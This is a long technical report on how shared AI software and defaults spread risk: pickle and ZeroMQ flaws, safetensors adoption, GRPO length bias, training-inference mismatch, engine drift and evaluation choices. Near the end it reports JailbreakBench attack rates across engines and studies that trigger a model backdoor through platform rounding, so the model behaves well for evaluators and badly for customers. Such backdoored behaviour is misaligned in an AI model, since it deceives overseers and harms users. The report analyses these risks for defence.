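Copied code gets neither the updates nor the alerts that an installed package gets. When vLLM changed its default engine, SGLang's users got no update. The CVE record for the flaw names vLLM, so a scanner relying on that record would not flag SGLang. Oligo uses the term "shadow vulnerabilities" for known flaws that remain in a project without a CVE number of their own. SGLang and Sarathi-Serve both had such flaws when Oligo published its findings.

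A maintainer who hears about the original fix may still be unable to reuse it. The six ShadowMQ projects had built different systems around the same few lines of code, and the four that fully fixed the flaw each did so differently. vLLM's fix was a newer engine, which SGLang could not simply copy into its own file. Within SGLang, separate teams had to fix separate modules.

Fixing a shared library can work better when the flaw comes from one of its functions. According to The Hacker News, the developers of ZeroMQ's Python library also addressed the problem in the library. A safer version of recv_pyobj() could protect every project that calls it and installs the update. But SGLang's broker received raw data from ZeroMQ and then called pickle directly, so changing recv_pyobj() would not have protected it.

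A public fix shows attackers what to search for. Meta's fix in October 2024 revealed a dangerous combination of two well-known tools. The vLLM and TensorRT-LLM disclosures followed seven months later, and anyone could have run the same search as Oligo in the meantime. Dong and colleagues describe this as a race, in which maintainers of related projects must check their code before attackers do, and AI tools are making the search easier for both.

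Open-source projects can hardly keep repairs secret, because anyone can read the changes. A researcher can instead look for variants of a flaw before publishing and warn every affected project at once. Dong and colleagues withheld attack details and identifying numbers for still-unrepaired flaws. Oligo also contacted projects privately, but eventually named two that remained vulnerable.

Outsiders can't give this kind of warning to a frontier lab that has copied public code into a private engine, because they don't know the copy exists. Attackers can't search the lab's code either, but they can try a published attack on any connection they can reach.

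## Safer defaults for model files

Projects that contain copies of the same flaw must each repair their own copy. The move from pickle to safer model files is a better test of whether one shared tool can protect many developers, because most people save and load models through a few libraries, whose maintainers changed the defaults.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes hold the length of the header as a whole number. The header comes next, written in JSON, and gives each tensor's (array of numbers) name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

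EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* gives an example that saves a 10-by-100 array of zeros under the name "embeddings". At four bytes each, the numbers fill 4,000 bytes, and the header is one line of about 70 characters. To load the file, a program reads the header's length and then the header, and copies the 4,000 bytes into memory. Unlike a pickle file, the file contains no instructions for the program to carry out.

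According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the simple layout also lets a program use the numbers straight from the disk, or read one tensor without loading the whole model.

The format's main limitation is that it can't store a model's architecture, which is the set of calculations that use the weights. A program that loads the model usually gets the architecture from a library such as Transformers. If the architecture is too new for the library, the model's publisher can put Python code for it in the repository, but running a stranger's code is as risky as loading a stranger's pickle file. Transformers therefore runs this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option.

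PyTorch has a similar function, torch.hub, which downloads models together with their code. It used to run code from unfamiliar repositories after only a warning. According to the release notes *pypi torch 2.11.0*, it now asks the user to confirm first.

### How the defaults changed

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-generator company Stability AI then hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the library. Trail of Bits delivered its report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), in May 2023. According to EleutherAI's summary, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found imprecise wording in the specification and missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format, and the developers fixed both.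 The three organisations that commissioned the audit planned to adopt the format, so they had an interest in a good result, but they published the full report.

Hugging Face changed Transformers in stages. At first, the library loaded safetensors files over pickle files only if the user had installed safetensors separately. Version 4.30.0 made safetensors "a core dependency of transformers", so everyone who updated received it. Version 4.35.0, in November 2023, began saving new PyTorch models as safetensors files, though users could still choose the old format, according to the release notes *pypi transformers 4.35.0*. EleutherAI's post says Hugging Face waited between the two versions so that enough people would already have safetensors and could open the new files even with a fairly old version of Transformers.

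Version 5.0.0 of Transformers removed the choice, which broke an export function in LLaMA-Factory, the fine-tuning tool, because it still passed the old setting. In *The Breaking Change* (2026), alm0stsurely, the contributor who fixed the function, describes a small repair that leaves the setting out for newer versions. Downstream projects had to do some work to get the safer behaviour, but far less than designing it themselves would have taken.

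PyTorch's developers had a harder problem, because their torch.load function had to keep opening years of existing pickle files. They kept the format but restricted the interpreter that reads it. In weights-only loading, an option since version 1.13 in November 2022, the interpreter can use only the functions and classes needed for ordinary tensors and a few simple types. According to PyTorch's documentation, the interpreter can't import anything else while loading.

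PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that weights-only loading would become the default, and made the change in version 2.6. PyTorch's notice to developers, *BC-Breaking Change*, mentions an attack by a ByteDance intern on large computing clusters as a recent example of the danger. An insider can put a malicious file where colleagues will load it, so the risk isn't limited to public downloads.

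| Way of loading | What a malicious file can do by design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pickle | Call any function Python can find | No protection |
| Weights-only pickle | Call functions on an approved list | Rejects some harmless models |
| Safetensors | Supply wrong numbers | Can't store the architecture |

### How much pickle remains

Two studies measured how common pickle is among popular Hugging Face repositories, those with about 1,000 or more downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of 16,661 repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories, but they included only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age, so the two figures don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in about a year.

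Both studies' findings are consistent with a change of default, which affects every new file but no old ones. But the default probably doesn't fully explain them. GGUF, another format that can't call functions, appeared in August 2023 and became popular because it loads quickly. Neither study compared developers who received the new default with similar developers who didn't.

Kellas and colleagues found that repositories containing pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, and that the number was rising. About 1.7 billion of these downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors files. A recent version of Transformers would normally choose the safetensors copy, so most of these downloads needn't have involved loading a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle files are more worrying. They had over 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

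Some large AI developers still publish pickle files. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 of them in the newer repositories, including files from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI. The most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. This is direct evidence of what a frontier lab releases publicly, but not of which formats OpenAI uses internally.

### Why old files remain

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,032 repositories that existed before safetensors and were still active in 2024. It found 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% of which came from Hugging Face's automatic converter, which makes a safetensors copy of a PyTorch model and offers it to the owner. Most of the remaining 18 or so came after November 2023, when Transformers began saving in the new format by default. The timing suggests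 that the default had some effect, but the number of changes is very small.

Of the owners who accepted a converted file, 98.7% also kept the old one. This helps people whose software can't read safetensors, but it leaves the unsafe file available to any program that loads it by name.

Many models never received a safe copy. Across about 35,000 repositories, owners had accepted only 13.9% of the converter's proposals, and 83.5% were still open. Anyone can ask the converter to process a public model, so some owners may never have noticed a stranger's request. Others wanted to check the new file first, and a few reported that it was corrupted or that the model performed worse. The acceptance rate was higher in 2024, at 30.6%.

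The converter also created a risk, because it had to load a pickle file before converting it. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to hijack the conversion service, which had permission to propose changes to other people's repositories.

Models fine-tuned from old files can also fail to adopt the safer format. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced one text classifier that a scanning service had flagged for a possible pickle attack. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, and only four used safetensors.

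### Users who switch the protection off

Weights-only loading rejects any model that needs a function outside its approved list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that had only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one file that wouldn't load this way. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

Some libraries deal with this by turning the protection off for everyone. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so because its own models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's approved list. One of these models has had over a million downloads. A person who follows its loading instructions loses the protection without choosing to, and may assume that PyTorch's default still applies.

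PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, is meant to make this unnecessary. It analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions the library's models need, and allows only those. In tests it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. But it rejected 36 of the 51 harmless models from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, so YOLO users would still have a reason to switch PickleBall off.

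Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for unsafe loading and found references to 3,757 flagged models in 5,040 GitHub repositories, though many were in tests or other code that isn't run in a product. They examined 817 repositories more closely and found 533 places where a program could load a flagged model without protection against pickle-style attacks. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard to set, and in the other 261, the programmer had disabled or omitted an available one.

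That last figure probably overstates the danger for people with up-to-date software. The same call to torch.load, with weights-only loading left unspecified, is unprotected in PyTorch 2.5 but protected in version 2.6. Similarly, Transformers loads a safetensors file by default if the repository has one.

The number of programs that switch on trust_remote_code is a better sign of deliberate choice, because the setting is off by default. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places that switched it on for flagged models. They found no program in their sample that checked where a model had come from or whether someone had altered it. A programmer who copies a working example may also copy the setting, and users of the new program then never get to decide whether to trust the remote code.

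### What scanners can and can't catch

Hugging Face also scans pickle files and shows the results on the model's page. Of the files in Qin and colleagues' sample that had a result, it labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. The researchers classed all 21 unsafe files as harmless. Hugging Face gave a third of the files the "caution" label, which leaves users to judge whether an unfamiliar function name is suspicious.

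Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on these 21 files, other harmless files that Hugging Face hadn't scanned, and a set of known attacks. Hugging Face uses PickleScan.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files it flagged, of those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling approves only functions it knows to be safe, so it flagged nearly everything. ModelScan looks for functions known to be dangerous, which produces fewer false alarms but can miss dangerous functions that aren't on its list. All three scanners also failed to scan one group of malicious files. A scanner has to find and interpret a file's contents exactly as the loading library will, because an attacker may be able to hide something wherever the scanner and the library differ.

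The researchers' scanner, DITTO, follows the steps in a pickle file without running the dangerous ones, then checks how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. They built the test set themselves, and attackers hadn't yet had a chance to adapt to the tool.

It is also hard to tell how many flagged models are real attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an earlier scan of Hugging Face in which 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch. One of them tried to give someone remote control of the victim's computer. But this model and many of the others seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them.

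Scanning is still useful for the pickle files that remain, particularly against attackers who make no effort to hide.

### Flaws in the safe loading mode

In April 2025, a vulnerability record showed that a malicious file could run commands on a user's computer even with weights-only loading turned on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's official documentation had treated weights-only loading as safe. The flaw exposed careful users who had turned the protection on because they didn't trust a file.

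PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, which also made weights-only loading the default, so no stable release had both the flaw and the new default. Anyone who had already updated was safe from the flaw when the record appeared.

The next flaw did affect users of the default, weights-only loading. Before PyTorch 2.10.0, a malicious file loaded this way could corrupt memory and possibly run code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), which rates the flaw 8.8. Fixes also don't reach everyone at once. Debian's page on the same flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*, lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the operating system as vulnerable. One is version 2.6.0, which has the safer default but not this fix.

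These are common-cause failures of a safeguard, since a single mistake removed the protection from many developers. But the old default is no better, because an attacker needs no flaw to exploit ordinary pickle loading. Weights-only loading could leave people worse off only if they trusted it so much that they opened files they would otherwise have avoided.

Safetensors has no interpreter for an attacker to escape from, which rules out this type of mistake. Its library could still contain ordinary bugs, although it is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The library is also a package like any other, and a safe file format wouldn't protect against a malicious release of it.

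In April 2026, Hugging Face transferred the project to the PyTorch Foundation, so no single company now owns it. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work.

### Why safetensors spread

Safetensors probably spread partly because users gave up little by adopting it. Its faster loading also gave people with no interest in security a reason to switch. EleutherAI, which was promoting the format, said in its announcement that safetensors loads models around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. Speed clearly mattered to some users. In one of the discussions that Casey and colleagues read, a developer explained that the point of safetensors was more the faster loading than the precaution.

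The converter let the owner of an old model accept a finished file without learning how the format worked. People who saved new models with Transformers didn't have to do anything.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to make the change. It ran the most popular site for sharing models, maintained the library that many people used to load them, and had designed the new format. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects built on different frameworks, including Keras, TensorFlow and Ultralytics, often call the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch a model. They suggest that making these functions safer could protect users of many frameworks.

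PyTorch was a similarly powerful gatekeeper for weights-only loading, but the feature offered users no extra speed and stopped some of their models from working. Some libraries switched it off, while others adopted it more widely. For example, two scripts in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime now explicitly request it when they load saved models (onnxruntime, *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*). This also protects people who run those scripts with an older version of PyTorch that has the option but not the new default.

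Neither change reached the pickled messages inside vLLM and SGLang, because those programs weren't loading model files.

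## Defaults that change training and model behaviour

Some defaults change what a model learns or how it answers, even without an attacker. An unsafe default for loading files, by contrast, does harm only when someone supplies a malicious file. Defaults that affect training or behaviour can be harder to notice, because the software doesn't crash and slight drops in model quality aren't catalogued with CVE numbers as security vulnerabilities are.

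### An averaging rule that favours long wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a program scores its answers. The training library then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the library has to divide the credit or blame for each answer among its tokens.

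Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced. For each question, it takes a group of G answers from the model and compares their rewards. Answer i gets an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is its reward, and mean(R) and std(R) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Correct answers have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage. Apart from a limit on the size of each update, GRPO adjusts the weights to increase

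(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ rᵢₜ Aᵢ

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The term rᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t of that answer, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the factor 1/|oᵢ| creates a length bias. If a wrong answer receives a total penalty of 1, each token receives 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less, and the model's wrong answers get longer. Among correct answers, short ones get more encouragement per token.

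Dividing by std(R) causes another bias, towards very easy and very hard questions. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one is correct, it is about 0.33, so that question gets about 1.5 times as much weight as the first.

Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO): TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by the length of the answer, but all five programs did. The researchers suspect that programmers carried this step over from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which libraries pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Dividing by a fixed length affects every token equally, but answers in reinforcement learning vary in length, so dividing by their length introduces a bias.

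The error also made some research results look more independent than they were. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model wrote longer answers as training progressed, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason more thoroughly. Other groups reproduced the growth, but the code for at least two of these reproductions, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, contained the length bias. The matching results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the view that longer answers reflect better reasoning.

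To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths questions with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by std(R) and divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the model improved. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while with Dr. GRPO they grew much less. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO and accuracy was about the same, so in this experiment the bias mostly wasted computing time.

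Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the length term alone. *RL in Name Only* (2025) provides some separate evidence. In its experiments with a simpler training method, a model that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than one that learned only from correct answers, as the formula predicts.

### How the libraries responded

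Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, changed the default. According to TRL's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, TRL now divides by the total number of tokens in a batch of answers, so each token of a long answer counts as much as each token of a short one in the same batch. This method, called DAPO, reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because the total varies from batch to batch. Users can remove the remaining bias by selecting Dr. GRPO. TRL still divides by the standard deviation unless the user turns this off, so most users' training probably still has the bias towards very easy and very hard questions.

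The developers of another training library, AReaL, removed the division by length from their default GRPO settings. The documentation for verl presents Dr. GRPO as an extension that users must switch on. Switching it on may not have been enough for some users, because Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that they had to fix a bug in verl's version before running their own experiments.

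The original averaging is still in use. The version of GRPO in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides by the length of each answer. In November 2026, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* was still recommending Dr. GRPO for models whose answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. As with model files, changing the defaults doesn't update old copies of the code.

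All this evidence concerns open-source libraries and fairly small models, so it doesn't show whether frontier labs inherited the same averaging rule.

### When two engines disagree about one model

Generating answers is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning, so developers usually use a fast inference engine for it, such as vLLM or SGLang. A separate training engine then calculates how likely the model was to produce each token and updates the weights. Both engines load the same weights, but they use different kernels and add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ and they can compute different probabilities for the same token. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

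Yu and colleagues define the mismatch for a single token as a ratio of probabilities:

kₜ = p_train(yₜ) / p_infer(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token, and p_train and p_infer are the probabilities that the training and inference engines give it after the same preceding text. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gives it 0.45, the ratio is 0.9. This ratio differs from r in the GRPO formula, which compares the model before and after an update.

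The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences can build up. For example, a thousand ratios of 1.001 multiply to about 2.7.

The mismatch matters because these methods assume that the answers come from the model that the library is updating. If the inference engine produces some tokens too often, training gives them too much weight.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026) tested whether a mismatch between the probabilities computed by the inference and training engines is enough to ruin a training run. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's, and compared it with vLLM. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with vLLM improved at first but began to get worse after step 280. Its average reward fell from 0.574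 to 0.255 on the training problems, and from 0.293 to 0.067 on the AIME 2024 maths competition. With VeXact, the rewards kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so it was very probably the cause.

The average disagreement was small, but in a run with a smaller model, the two engines' probabilities for a few tokens differed by a factor of about 2.7. In the first ten steps of a run with vLLM, 17.3% of tokens became less likely when training should have made them more likely, or the reverse, compared with none with VeXact.

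### A number format that most developers inherit

Qi and colleagues trace the mismatch to BF16, the number format that most developers use for training. BF16 and the older FP16 format both store a number in 16 bits. BF16 can store much larger and smaller numbers, which makes pretraining more stable, but it rounds more coarsely. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16. Reinforcement learning gains little from BF16's wider range, because pretraining has already settled the rough size of the model's numbers. Here too, a convention that suits pretraining seems to have become the default for a later stage where it works less well.

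Switching both engines to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. To test the effect on training, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should eventually bring the model close to 100% on these. With BF16, ordinary training peaked at 73% accuracy in verl and 84% in Oat, another library, then collapsed in both. With FP16, training accuracy reached 99%.

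FP16 also gave better results than BF16 on a larger, 14-billion-parameter model and on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, called experts. Qi and colleagues don't recommend FP16 for everything, since some numbers in extremely large models may exceed its range.

Their explanation is compatible with the VeXact study, which attributes the mismatch to differences in the engines' code. Two programs that add numbers in different orders would get the same results if they never had to round, so finer rounding brings their results closer together. But rounding alone doesn't explain the largest mismatches. Yu and colleagues found that in mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts in the two engines, and the resulting error passes through every later layer.

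### Corrections for the mismatch

Developers can also keep BF16 and correct for the mismatch between the engines. The standard method, importance sampling, multiplies each token's effect on the weights by the ratio kₜ, so a token with a ratio of 0.9 counts for 10% less. Qi and colleagues estimate that existing versions of this correction add about 25% to the computation needed for training, whereas switching to FP16 takes only a few lines of code.

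In principle this removes the bias for each token, but a few tokens have such large ratios that they can dominate an update. In one mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that the exact correction made their upper bound on the random error more than 20 times higher than without it. Most fixes therefore limit the ratio or discard extreme cases. Yu and colleagues' method sets a stricter limit for tokens that the model is confident about, and it had the highest average score of the methods they tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

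The right correction also depends on the cause of the mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) distinguishes two causes. One is the engines' arithmetic, particularly when the inference engine uses quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save time and memory. The other is delay, since some systems let the inference engine keep using old weights while training continues. The error from arithmetic stays about the same size, but the error from delay grows because each biased update affects the next one.

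They trained a very small model for 40 steps on a number puzzle and tested two corrections, importance sampling and score centering. Score centering subtracts the average push that the inference engine's tokens give the weights regardless of reward. The table shows the model's accuracy after training. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and reached 46.5% without a deliberate mismatch.

| Correction | Quantized engine | Engine with old weights |
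|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

A library that made score centering its default would work very well for users with quantized engines but badly for users with old weights. The experiment was short and used only 64 test problems, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 46.5% and 12.2% is large.

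TRL now applies a correction by default whenever vLLM generates the answers. According to Hugging Face, TRL's current settings discard any answer whose overall ratio exceeds three. In Qi and colleagues' tests with BF16, this method, with the same limit, was the only correction that kept GRPO from collapsing. But it was slow and reached 95% on the training problems, compared with 99% for FP16.

Qi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a deployment gap. Even a perfect correction tunes the weights for the training engine, but customers use the model through an inference engine.

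### The same model on different engines

The choice of inference engine can also affect a model after training. Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with Transformers and found that the choice of engine changed one model's score by up to 16.6 percentage points.

Total scores understate how much the answers changed. On the maths problems with the 16.6-point gap, Ollama and Transformers gave different final answers to 27.4% of the questions. Some of these changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, or into another wrong one, so they didn't lower the score.

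Some of the largest differences came from defaults that a user can correct. Many models expect a special marker at the beginning of the text, and Ollama added one even when the researchers had prepared the prompt themselves and asked for it to be left unchanged. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse a token. The penalty can cause errors in calculations, which often repeat the same numbers. The table shows how many percentage points each correction added to a model's score on the maths problems.

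| Default corrected | Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra marker | Ollama | 8.34 | 7.35 |
| Extra marker | LMDeploy | Not reported | 4.70 |
| Repetition penalty | Ollama | 1.67 | 11.67 |

The gains aren't additive. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the two gains sum to 19 points, which is more than the whole gap. The same defaults had no overall effect on a third model, Qwen3 4B, whose prompt format doesn't use the marker. A developer who tested only that model could reasonably conclude that the defaults were harmless.

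Numerical drift is harder to correct. Engines save time by reusing calculations for text they have already processed, but this changes the order of later additions and therefore how the results are rounded. Engines can also break ties differently. When two tokens have exactly equal scores, Transformers always picks the one with the lower number in its vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel calculation happens to return. Either difference can change one token, and then every token after it.

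The researchers found no optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores. When they made LMDeploy break ties the way Transformers does, the DeepSeek model's score on a set of 198 science questions fell by 3.54 percentage points, or seven answers.

For 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as with Transformers, partly because their scores were far apart. In the exception, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 33.3% on the science questions with Transformers, behind Qwen3 4B at 35.9%, but finished half a point ahead with LMDeploy. The engine therefore matters most when developers compare two similar models or two versions of one model.

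Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 to find out whether researchers report the engine. A language model identified 9,018 papers whose researchers had run open models themselves. Of these, 2,257 provided no code, and 36% of that group named the engine. Among 6,098 papers with a GitHub repository, about 63% listed the software needed to run the code. These lists may omit version numbers, so the share of experiments that others could repeat exactly is probably lower.

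Pape and colleagues tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on engines they ran themselves. Their results may not apply to much larger models or to commercial services that tune and monitor their own engines.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

Ordinary bugs can have effects like those of a bad default. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) collects 90 "silent errors" from the engines vLLM and SGLang, which kept answering requests but gave worse answers. One bug in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a test of common-sense reasoning by nearly 30% without a warning. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was mishandling how the model uses earlier text.

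In the 70 resolved cases, the most common symptom was a lower benchmark score. About half of the errors came from the code for particular models or from low-level kernels. In about half of all cases, developers found the cause partly by comparing the engine with another program, usually a slower reference. This only works if the other program doesn't have the same mistake, so even people who run only one engine benefit from there being several.

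### The compiler fault at Anthropic

A fault in shared software can degrade a frontier lab's models too, as happened at Anthropic in August and September 2025. On 25 August, the company deployed a change meant to improve how Claude chooses its next token. The change exposed a dormant bug in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips. XLA incorrectly translated a step that used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system then selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

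Anthropic withdrew the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident page, reports that the fault had also affected Claude Opus 3, where Anthropic withdrew the change on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault in that model. It then switched to an exact method with more precise arithmetic and worked with XLA's developers on repairing the compiler, a repair that could also protect other XLA users.

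According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Using several types of hardware limited the damage from a bug in the compiler for Google's chips (TPUs), because the bug couldn't affect requests that ran on the other chips. The mix of hardware also made the bug harder to find, since users of the same model had different experiences.

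The other two faults were in Anthropic's own systems. One, which sent requests to the wrong servers, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 at its worst, according to InfoQ. Anthropic received more complaints in spring 2026, this time about its programming tool, Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes these to three product changes, including one to how much effort the model puts into reasoning. The model weights hadn't changed. Of the six causes in the two episodes, only the compiler bug is known to have come from a shared component. A lab's own defaults can therefore do as much damage as shared ones, although only to its own customers.

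### Effects on safety

Nearly all of these measurements concern accuracy. The most direct evidence about safety is a small test in which Pape and colleagues gave two models prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to make a model produce harmful answers. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the share of successful attacks varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently across engines.

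The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of engine. With vLLM, about 52% of attacks succeeded against the DeepSeek model and 2% against Llama. The 8.9-point difference may therefore be typical only of models with weak safeguards. Pape and colleagues investigated the causes of drift using only maths and science questions, so it is unclear whether a correctable default, such as the extra marker, explains the difference.

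The training studies provide no direct evidence on safety, because their experiments rewarded correct answers to maths problems and number puzzles. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A biased average or a mismatch between engines could plausibly weaken that training, but refusal might be so easy to learn that neither would make much difference.

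Attackers may be able to exploit numerical differences. Pape and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which researchers used the rounding behaviour of particular platforms or kernels to activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model. Such a model could behave well on an evaluator's machine and badly on a customer's. A lab that serves its own model can reduce this risk by testing it on the engine its customers will use. It can't do this for a model whose weights it publishes, because each person who downloads them chooses an engine and usually accepts its defaults.

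## Shared evaluation tools and evaluators

Developers usually rely on tests to find out whether a fault has made a model worse, or whether a new model can do something dangerous. Many developers use the same test software, questions and testing companies, so a mistake in any of these can mislead several developers about their models at once. In 2026, a mistake by one testing company also gave several developers' models internet access when they should have been offline.

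### What an evaluation framework fixes

One example evaluation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, tests whether a model can work out what people believe. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it, and the dataset lists "pantry" as the target answer.

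The framework first puts the question into a prompt. In the institute's example, it asks the model to reason step by step, collects the answer, and then has the model criticise and revise it. A user who asked the same question without these extra steps might get a different score.

The framework then scores the answer. Suppose the model writes, "Hannah will look in the pantry, because she put it there." A scoring rule that requires an exact match with "pantry" would reject this answer. A rule that only searches for the word would accept it, along with "either the bucket or the pantry". The institute's example avoids both problems by asking a model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target. Inspect uses the model being tested as the judge unless the user chooses another.

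The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model answers this question correctly 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent.

| Rule for passing the question | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 60% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 93.6% |
| Correct on most of three attempts | 64.8% |
| Correct on all three attempts | 21.6% |

All four numbers describe the same model, and each rule can be sensible. A test for dangerous abilities might count the best of several attempts, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A customer who wants a reliable assistant cares more about the last row.

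Hannah's question needs no tools, although a model with web search might find the dataset and its answers online. Programming and hacking tasks require them, so someone has to decide where the model's commands will run. Frameworks usually offer a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can do little damage. Whoever sets it up also decides whether it has internet access.

Even if two developers make all these choices the same way, their inference engines can still produce different scores, as Pape and colleagues found.

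### One model, three MMLU scores

A 2023 case shows how much these choices can matter. MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. In *What's Going On with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), Hugging Face compared three programs that run the test: the original code from MMLU's creators, Stanford University's HELM, and EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which the leaderboard used.

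| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

The programs worded their prompts slightly differently and used different rules to decide which answer the model had chosen. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "B. The liver". The original code compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and marked the model right if B had the highest. HELM checked what the model would write next, so it marked the model wrong if any other word was more probable than B. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, such as "B. The liver".

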